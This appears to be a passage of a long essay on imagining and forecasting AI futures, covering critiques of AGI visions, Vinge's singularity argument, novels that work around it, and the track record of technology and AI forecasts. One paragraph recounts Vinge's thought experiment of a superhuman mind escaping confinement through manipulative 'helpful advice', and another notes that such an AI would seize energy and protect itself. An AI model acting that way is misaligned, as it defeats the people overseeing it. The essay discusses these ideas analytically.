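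Belief in a vision of the future can also help make it true. O'Sullivan thinks the future is narrowing to match the prediction of AGI because the prediction attracted the resources. This doesn't apply to every claim in these essays. Investors can pay for more data centres, but their belief that AI will prevent Alzheimer's disease doesn't make the biology any easier.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a group of connected movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, a link that many people in the movements reject, and recommend building AI for specific, well-defined tasks instead of AGI. Their history can explain why certain people find AGI attractive, and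 it gives reasons to ask whom a supposed utopia would exclude. It can't settle whether AGI is possible, because people with bad motives can still make correct technical forecasts.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three groups through one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed up AI and believes that technology can solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, wants communities to help shape technology and to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev think that some critical scholars are fatalistic too, because they see AI's harms as too deeply rooted for reform to work. But they also say that this camp supports regulation and influenced the European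 Union's AI Act, so the charge can't apply to all of it.

Critics can also have a bias toward the familiar. O'Sullivan proposes union agreements on how software manages workers, worker-controlled data trusts, and citizens' assemblies on police use of AI. These may be good answers to present problems, but a union's power depends on an employer needing its members, and AGI could change that just as it could change wages. O'Sullivan's focus on the present is sensible if AGI is far off or impossible, but otherwise his alternatives need the same scrutiny as the jobs Altman imagines.

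The three groups that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare are all based in the United States, which makes it hard to speak of a single Western vision. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects a premise that many in these groups share, saying in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. Altman similarly calls society itself "a form of advanced intelligence" in *The Intelligence Age*, but then describes a new intelligence made of chips.

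Western and non-Western governments also share some assumptions about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The four governments had different cultural, political and economic aims, but all of them presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for state leadership. An author who moves a scenario from San Francisco to Beijing may therefore still assume that AI is inevitable.

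## Whether a world after a technological singularity can be depicted

The criticisms so far assume that authors could do better by questioning familiar institutions or calculating growth rates. Vernor Vinge argued that writers can't portray minds far more capable than their own, so no amount of care would help them depict a world where such minds exist. If he was right, an author who fills such a world with offices and elections has forecast it as well as anyone could.

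### From Good's machine to Vinge's wall

The British statistician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

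Vinge came to the problem through his own fiction. In March 1966, the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that gains human intelligence from a link to a computer. He never wrote what would have been the important story, a sequel about the first human enhanced this way. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes Vinge's account of trying something similar. The rejection letter from John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

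Vinge quotes only those two sentences, so his explanation may not have been Campbell's. He says that extrapolation fails whenever writers imagine intelligences greater than their own. In a longer extract in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, he adds that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. He says writers can only "creep up on the Singularity".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied this lesson to the real future. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, whether through AI, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They had once set their wildest futures millions of years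 ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" only decades away.

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, in which it can mark a point where a simple model stops working. He later explained to critics that he didn't mean anything would become infinite.

### Can anyone predict a better player?

Vinge never set his argument out formally, but it can be put in three steps:

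1. To predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, a person must be as intelligent as that agent.
2. After the singularity, agents more intelligent than humans shape the world.
3. Humans therefore can't predict or depict that world.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about exact prediction with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves without running the program.

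One exception is noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, so a superhuman player could not surprise us with better moves. Even in chess, a player in check may have only one legal reply. But running an economy or doing scientific research involves far more options than either game, so the claim seems right for most of what superhuman agents would do.

The claim is also fairly modest, because forecasters can't predict exactly what ordinary people will do either. An economist can forecast a recession without knowing which shops will close. Being unable to predict some actions rules out a forecast only if it depends on them.

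Authors also have an advantage over chess players, because they control the world in which their characters think. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first, spend months arranging the clues and then let the detective solve the case in an afternoon. A writer can use the same method to portray someone faster, better informed and more perceptive than any real person.

Vinge would call such a character weakly superhuman. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs from ours in kind, as ours does from a dog's. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life, at any speed, would give a dog's mind a single human insight. He also complained that most speculation about superintelligence covers only the weak version. This is another bias toward the familiar, since a very fast human is much easier to picture than a mind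 of another kind.

### Would such minds shape everything?

The argument also assumes that superhuman agents would control enough of the world to make it unpredictable. Vinge thought people couldn't keep them confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

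But an agent that escapes confinement may not want to control everything. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records a debate on Vinge's ideas that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. One of the 13 commenters, the physicist Michael Nielsen, compared the relationship between superhuman machines and people to that between people and bacteria, which live in the same places without either ruling the other. Vinge found this kind of coexistence plausible. The superhumans might even prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster.

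If superhumans left part of human life alone, an author could describe that part much as it is now, but would have to explain why the superhumans had no use for the land, energy and materials that people live on. Vinge warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind.

### Knowing who will win

The weakest step is the conclusion, because people can often predict the result of an agent's actions without predicting the actions. A chess novice watching a grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be nearly certain who will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome.

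He shows that the two kinds of knowledge are separate by imagining another player, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

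Also, if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves in order to win, but your list of probabilities for its next move doesn't include that knowledge.

This reply works well for chess because we know the players want to win, but nobody yet knows what a superhuman AI would want. Arbital partly answers this by pointing out that some means are useful for almost any goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. We might therefore expect a superhuman AI to gather energy and protect its equipment, whatever else it did.

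An author who knows the result still knows little about what to put in a scene. The novice can predict that white will win but can't say where the pieces will stand at the end. Similarly, an author may be confident that a superhuman AI will get the energy it wants without knowing whether it will build solar panels, fusion reactors or something nobody has thought of. Film-makers who need a brilliant game of chess can copy one from a real tournament, but novelists have no superhuman society to copy.

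### Limits on any mind

Some limits apply to any agent, however intelligent. If physicists are right that nothing can travel faster than light, no AI can communicate quickly between stars, so a civilisation spread over many stars must leave many decisions to its local parts. Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so a superhuman mind couldn't predict its path any further ahead than we could.

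Scarcity would remain too, since energy and matter are finite. Natural selection would also continue wherever many agents copy themselves. If some make more copies than others and the copies inherit that tendency, their kind will become more common. We can predict this without understanding the agents' thoughts, though this prediction is of little use if a single agent controls everything and prevents competition.

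In an email discussion after the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney considered the common comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. Insects don't understand us, he wrote, but they predict some of our behaviour well enough by instinct. Butterflies avoid large animals, including the people who try to catch them, while lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive among us. We might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to us.

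But insects have these instincts because, over a very long time, the ones without them died. Humans have not gone through a similar process with superhuman minds. And even if a butterfly's instincts work well, they would not help it describe a city.

Hanson went further than Finney by applying ordinary economics and social science to the period after superhuman minds appear, as he later did at length in *The Age of Em*. He argued that once a creature can think in general terms, as humans can, it can understand more capable minds at least in outline. He complained that calling the future "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about it, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying.

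Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this. He still suspected that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. For example, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while vast unconscious processes gave it extraordinarily good intuition. He now claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

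Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that a future can be too different from the present to picture, and said the main disagreement left was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people already agree that they can't picture what our descendants will be like in a billion years. Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which might be only decades away. If that change takes much longer, authors can still say a good deal about the first few decades, whatever happens later.

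### Unpredictable, unimaginable, incomprehensible

Vinge's critics and supporters often treat three problems as one. A future is unpredictable if we can't tell which of several possibilities will happen, unimaginable if the right possibility never occurs to us, and incomprehensible if we couldn't understand it even if someone explained it patiently.

Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but anyone can list the six possibilities. A medieval doctor would probably never have imagined sending pictures of a patient's bones across the world, but could have understood an X-ray if someone had explained it. A dog could watch television all its life without learning what a broadcast is.

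What people can imagine also depends on the subject. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but does know that it won't knock the board over. Similarly, an author may be unable to imagine an AI's discoveries in physics but able to say whether it controls the power supply.

The argument about Deep Blue shows that a more intelligent agent's actions are hard to predict, not that we couldn't understand them afterwards. Chess players study games played by computers and learn from moves that no human would have found. Vinge's comparison with a dog implies the much stronger claim that we couldn't understand them at all. That comparison may be misleading because humans, unlike dogs, already have language, writing and mathematics, and can divide a problem among thousands of people. In the 1998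 discussion, Damien Sullivan noted that people already said no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747.

These differences matter because a depiction need not be a prediction, so novelists can depict a future that forecasters cannot predict. If the real future is unimaginable, a novelist can still invent a different one that is strange in its own way. Only incomprehensibility would prevent a faithful story, and it would mainly prevent one told from inside a superhuman mind. A story told from outside could still show what such a mind did to a river or a human family.

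Whether such a world can be depicted also depends on the form of the depiction. Sullivan imagined people dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national output. The economist's model might fit that world as well as before, even though a novelist would have no characters left to write about.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge speculates about what lies beyond his own wall. He suggests that superhuman minds might use minds of about human ability for narrow tasks, and that some of these lesser minds might be so single-minded that we would now consider them mentally ill. He expects minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also reasons that a person who lived for thousands of years without growing mentally would come to resemble a repeating tape. Readers can dispute these claims about such a world, although he doesn't describe what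 a day in it would be like.

### Jameson's different limit

Fredric Jameson, an American Marxist literary critic, also thought that writers fail to imagine radically different futures, but for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds. In his 1982 essay "Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?", he argued that utopian writing is most revealing where it fails, because failed attempts to describe a perfect society expose what the writers' own society prevents them from imagining. He attributed this failure to the limits that people's economic system and culture set on everyone's thought, rather than to a lack of imagination in individual writers.

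Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) can illustrate the idea, although Jameson does not make this argument about the book. More imagined an island without private property, where people use gold for chamber pots. Yet the island has slaves, and wives answer to their husbands. More could imagine a society without money, which he saw as the root of much of the misery in England, but he kept forms of authority that few people around him questioned.

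Jameson's limit applies to any very different society, even one whose members are no more intelligent than we are, while Vinge's begins only when superhuman minds appear. Jameson's limit can also move as society changes, since a modern author has no trouble leaving slavery out of a utopia. Vinge's would remain for as long as readers and writers had unenhanced human minds. Vinge takes an author's failure to depict the future to show that it is beyond human understanding, whereas Jameson treats the failure as evidence about the present.

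Jameson's thesis is hard to test, because a critic can find some trace of the author's own time in almost any book and call it the limit of the author's imagination. But the thesis suggests another explanation for what Vinge noticed. A writer may be unable to picture life after the singularity because future minds would be more intelligent, or because the writer has never lived without wages, firms and states. Studying how other societies have lived might help in the second case but not in the first.

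### How novelists have worked around it

Novelists who accept Vinge's claim have still found several ways to write about the far future. Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) follows people who missed the singularity, so the book never shows it directly. They were inside stasis fields, where no time passes, when the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. They come out to an empty Earth and disagree about whether the others became something greater or died in a war or an invasion. By the main part of the story, 50 million years from now, a few hundred survivors are trying to restart civilisation while a detective investigates a murder.

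In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature by dividing the galaxy into zones that limit how well minds and machines can work. Superhuman Powers can exist only in the galaxy's outer reaches, while Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where no machine can become more intelligent than a person. Vinge described these zones as a "playing field" for trying out different possibilities. They let him write about starships, traders and a medieval war in a universe that also contains minds far beyond ours.

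The war takes place among the Tines, doglike creatures that become intelligent only in packs. Each pack is one person, who changes when a member dies or joins. This is close to the copying and merging of selves that Vinge thought would make the singularity so strange, but he shows it in creatures about as intelligent as we are. Authors can therefore sometimes depict the strangeness of a future mind without depicting its superior intelligence.

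A later novel in the same universe, *A Deepness in the Sky*, has no singularity that the story must keep out of view. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, pairs the novel with a scenario in which computers stop improving. In that scenario, programmers thousands of years later must choose between digging through ancient software and reinventing what it already does.

Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in *Nature* in 2000, is a story of about a thousand words in the form of a journal editorial. In the story, no one has sent the journal a report of original research for 25 years, because "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them in a way that ordinary people can't follow. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work, partly by taking apart the devices it produces. Chiang imagines what would happen to human science without ever describing a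 metahuman's thoughts.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) comes much closer to the event. It follows three generations of one family while machines take apart planets of the solar system to build computers. The minds running on them develop Economics 2.0, a system that people can take part in only by changing so much that they stop being human. Short passages between the scenes give the solar system's current computing power, which conveys the scale of the change without showing it from the inside. The family eventually flees, so the book, like Chiang's story, mostly shows what the change does to those who fall behind.

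### An excuse for familiar worlds

These methods all focus the story on minds of roughly human ability, and some keep much more that is familiar. The Slow Zone lets an author include interstellar trade and human captains, and survivors who missed the singularity bring their old loyalties and quarrels. Vinge's claim can therefore encourage writers to imagine familiar worlds, because it gives them a respectable reason not to try anything stranger.

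Most science fiction already had human captains before Vinge wrote, and authors usually didn't explain why there were no superhuman machines. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) was an exception, since its people had outlawed machines that imitate the human mind. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that such a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that someone else would break the law to get it first. A writer who has read the essay and still uses a ban has to answer that objection. Vinge's claim that a world after the singularity can't be depicted has made it easier to excuse writers for imagining a familiar future, but harder to accept one that they leave unexplained.

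The works described here can't show which effect is stronger, because they are unusual in addressing the problem openly. A researcher could take a random sample of novels set at least a century ahead, some published before 1983, when Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print, and some after 1993. For each novel, the researcher could record whether superhuman minds exist, whether the author explains their absence, and how many present-day institutions remain. If the claim leads authors to imagine familiar worlds, such explanations and present-day institutions should both be more common in the later books, especially those by authors who mention the singularity.

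A block is harmless in a novel if readers know it is there to make the story possible, but it causes more trouble in a forecast. If a forecaster predicts rapid AI progress until 2035 and goes no further, readers' last clear picture is of the world in 2034, and they may unknowingly assume that later years will resemble it. The forecaster could instead say which limits would still apply to any mind, such as energy and the speed of light, and which present institutions would no longer have the conditions they depend on.

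An author cannot defend a familiar world by saying that the real future is unknowable. If nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, nobody can know that people will still have jobs. Vinge's argument also assumes that the change will be enormous, so an author who accepts it has reason to doubt that daily life will stay much as it is.

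## Whether past forecasts predicted too little change or too much

A better defence of a familiar future would be evidence that forecasters usually expect too much change. Nobody can check depictions of a post-AGI world yet, but many older forecasts have passed their dates. In 1950, *Popular Mechanics* described the year 2000 through a family in Tottenville. Future Hype's *The Perils of Prediction* lists some of the details. Family helicopters are common, people eat food made from sawdust, and dirty plates dissolve in hot water. But electronics still use vacuum tubes, and holes punched in a roll of paper control automatic machinery. The housewife, Jane Dobson, cleans the house by hosing down the furniture.

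The article predicted too much change in transport and dishwashing, and too little in electronics and in who does the cleaning. Someone could therefore cite it as evidence that forecasters predict too much change or that they predict too little.

### Two collections of mistakes

Arthur C. Clarke argued in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that experts often predict too little change, through either a failure of nerve or a failure of imagination. In a failure of nerve, an expert has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, for example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. In a failure of imagination, the decisive fact is still undiscovered. Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of,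 but a few decades later scientists were working it out from starlight.

An author who describes a world where machines do all the work better and more cheaply, but where people still earn wages, resembles Newcomb more than Comte because the author has already stated the relevant facts.

Even people who imagine the future for a living can predict too little change. Big Issue retells Isaac Asimov's account of his story "Everest", which predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain and was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

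Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, argued the opposite in *Megamistakes* (1989). He reviewed forecasts of new products and growing markets, many from the 1960s, and found that most had failed because they expected too much. He thought forecasters were so impressed by what a technology could do that they forgot to ask whether people would pay for it.

In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) finds that *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, predicted too much change. The book forecast undersea colonies, where nobody lives, and automated grocery stores, which were feasible but which shoppers didn't want. According to Kay, projecting the pace of change up to 1966 forward would have greatly overestimated later change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

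Pessimists have also predicted too much change. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, quotes Paul Ehrlich's 1968 warning that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When that didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

These collections can't show which error is more common. Clarke looked for people who had called something impossible, so his cases were bound to be predictions of too little change. Schnaars looked at forecasts of growth, which mostly fail by predicting too much.

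### A rule that predicts no change

Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts over about two decades to give probabilities for political and economic events, typically whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. He then compared their accuracy with that of simple rules, including one that always predicts no change. The less accurate experts did no better than random guessing, and the more accurate ones barely beat the no-change rule. Tetlock later wrote, in a passage Luu quotes, that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

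The rule can outperform experts even when a lot changes. An expert does worse than the rule by expecting a change that never comes, but also by expecting growth where there is decline. The experts may have been right that the world was unstable but unable to predict what would happen next.

Predicting no change also becomes less accurate over longer periods. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling each year. A prediction that it will still be in power next year will be right 95% of the time, but a prediction that it will still be in power in 14 years will be right slightly less than half the time (0.95¹⁴). Tetlock's result is therefore much better evidence about the next election than about 2060.

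The economist Bryan Caplan has used something close to this rule in public bets. He waits for somebody to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, and by his own count he has won all 23 of these bets. Luu points out that a person who bets this way will never predict a large change until it is already very likely. The method is good for exposing exaggeration, but an author can't use it to work out what a changed world would look like.

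### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, scored the best-known part of Kahn and Wiener's book, a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

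The judges considered about 45% of the forecasts right. They gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no more than 50% were right in any other field.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, although he admits that the wording is ambiguous. He adds that 45% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the innovations an ordinary expert in 1967 would have expected.

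Albright's study measures how often Kahn and Wiener expected too much change, but not how often they expected too little. Every item on his list was an innovation they had forecast, so an item could fail only if the change didn't arrive in time, and inventions they overlooked weren't counted. Kay could therefore say that 1960s forecasters would have underestimated electronics, even though Albright's judges thought the computer forecasts were the best on the list.

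### Early, late or never

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, came closer to comparing the two errors, because he included predictions that things would stay the same. He checked Americans' predictions about technology from those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of continuity were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

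Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Wise's count supports Asimov's remark about cars and traffic jams.

The largest study is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Mullins's team collected 769 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as correct if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

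About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The rate was 41% for population, 37% for technology and only 18% for the economy. The team estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. But their test could only detect whether a method was worse than guessing, so it can't support that conclusion. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, which is below the estimated rate for guessing.

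Mullins reports that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found the same for technology, but it isn't independent support because it came out of an earlier project by the same firm. At first sight, this suggests that forecasters don't lean either way.

However, the team could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which in the main analysis meant 236 of 423 forecasts. Many of the other 187 predicted too much change, because the things they predicted never came, while some wrongly predicted continuity. If a forecaster predicts ten inventions, and three arrive two years early, three arrive two years late and four never arrive, the average timing error is zero even though the forecaster expected too much change.

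The expert forecasts, nearly all from a 1964 RAND Corporation study, included too many inventions but put the successful ones too late. Only 19 of the 58 predicted events took place, and those 19 happened, on average, about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. Vague wording may explain some of this gap. For example, the experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had fitted that description since 1942.

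### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is credited with saying that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Many writers now call this Amara's law, and it would reconcile the two positions.

Exponential growth bias would produce Amara's pattern if people also began with too much enthusiasm. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Excited observers expect it to grow by 5 a year instead, to 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. They expect too much for the first four years and too little from the fifth year onwards.

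There is little evidence for the law. If it applied to dates, forecasts for the near future should give arrival dates that are too early, and forecasts for the distant future should give dates that are too late. Mullins's team plotted timing errors against the length of the forecast and found no such trend. But their shortest forecasts were for ten years ahead, which may already be the long run, and they measured errors in arrival dates, while the law is about effects.

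The futurist Ray Kurzweil's record does not fit the law. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that about as many of the 2009 predictions were true as false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky describes Kurzweil as too aggressive overall, so the long-run predictions overshot more than the short-run ones. Kurzweil is only one person, and an unusually bold one.

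The law is also hard to refute because the short run has no defined length. If a technology disappoints after 15 years, a believer can say the long run hasn't started.

### What counts as a correct prediction

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they aren't famous for being right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score non-fiction predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he analysed those that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column is the total minus the predictions about technology alone.

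| Writer | All predictions | About technology alone | About technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 correct | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 |

All three predicted technology better than its effects on society, as Wise would have expected. Asimov correctly said in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke, who had criticised others for failures of nerve, predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

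As a group, the three writers were almost as accurate in their bold predictions as in their predictions overall. About 40% of the predictions that the scorers rated as going beyond existing trends came true, compared with 44% of all predictions. But the writers differed widely, with Clarke getting 14 of 24 bold predictions right and Heinlein only one of 17.

Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu thinks this is too kind. He objects to some of the predictions Arb marked as right, such as one that people "may well" make full use of computers for human creativity. Luu would leave out predictions like this because they can't turn out to be wrong.

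The percentages in the table also exclude predictions that Arb classed as ambiguous or a near miss. Asimov made 14 of these. His score would fall from 44% to 35% if they all counted as wrong and rise to 56% if they all counted as right.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary far more. An admirer counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", which gives the often repeated 86%. Luu checked the list behind that claim against what Kurzweil had literally predicted and got 7%. He graded two other futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, at 3% and 10%. Lenient grading produces much higher scores. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* rates about 80% of H. G. Wells's 1901 predictions as "at least partly" right. The futurist who writes Andy Hinesight put the figure at about 67% for his own and his colleagues' work.

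The grading rule can also determine the direction of error. Suppose someone wrote in 1970 that people would shop from home by 2000. A lenient judge would mark this as right, because some people did. A strict judge might take it to mean that most shopping would happen at home, and record it as predicting too much change. Strict grading of bold futurists will therefore produce many overestimates. It will produce few underestimates, because judges can easily mark a vague prediction of continuity, such as "families will still matter", as right or leave it out as too obvious to score.

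Luu's choice of people has a similar effect. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, which people rarely get onto by predicting little change. For comparison, he added a few people he remembered as accurate. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who predicted several moderate changes in computing in 2004. Luu scored Yegge's predictions at about 50% as written, and at seven or eight out of nine if roughly right counted as correct. This fits the idea that moderate forecasts do better, but Luu chose Yegge because he already thought Yegge had done well.

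### Forecasts of AI

Recent AI forecasts are precise enough to avoid many of these problems, but they still err in both directions. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but a model scored 33%. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group that predicted too much progress.

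Part of the difference may come from who was asked. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two predictions don't have to go together, because someone could expect AI to master the benchmarks quickly and still think they have little to do with human-level ability.

AI Futures Project, which created the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised this to about 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029, or around the end of 2028 at 75%. Lifland, one of the co-authors, says in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the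 timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so it was not simply an extreme story chosen for effect.

A single percentage obscures some awkward choices in the grading. The item on how much AI speeds up programmers scored only 17%. In a reply to readers of the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the team had overestimated this speed-up when they published the scenario. When grading, they compared a corrected figure for early 2026 with an uncorrected one for April 2025, which made real progress look small. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario.

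*Checking in on AI-2027*, a more favorable assessment written about six months after the forecast was published, estimated that progress was roughly one month behind the story. That would be over 80% of the predicted pace, though the estimate rested mostly on the predictions for mid-2025.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has been open to checking since 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he had predicted didn't appear. So a technical result and a government decision came sooner than he expected, while a social effect failed to arrive. (The praise comes from his co-author Scott Alexander.)

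Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. Its main clear error, the prediction that open-source models would fade, also concerned the world around the technology. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades that prediction as wrong. Of the essay's seven other major predictions, it grades three as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge.

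These gradings cover periods of about six months to five years and a handful of authors who know one another's work. They can show whether AI is improving at the predicted speed, but not yet whether the same authors are right about what AGI would do to society.

### The case for continuity

"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the strongest case for expecting continuity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually matter as much as electricity. But they distinguish inventing a new method from building products with it, and both from the much slower changes in how people and organisations work. A laboratory can publish a better model in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it on its own patients, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

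Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Even a forecaster in 1890 who fully understood motors could have predicted these gains decades too early.

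They also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If the same holds for future systems, the best forecast may be that offices, schools and courts will look much the same in ten years, even if the models improve enormously.

The record of older forecasts gives this argument some support. Kahn and Wiener's mistakes, Schnaars's failed products and the poor scores for predictions about society suggest that a device can work and still fail to change how people live.

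The AI Futures Project replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but an employee can start using a chatbot right away. Revenue figures give this reply some support, since the group's own grading found that sales ran ahead of its scenario, though the overall pace fell behind. However, companies can spend a great deal on AI before they change how they work.

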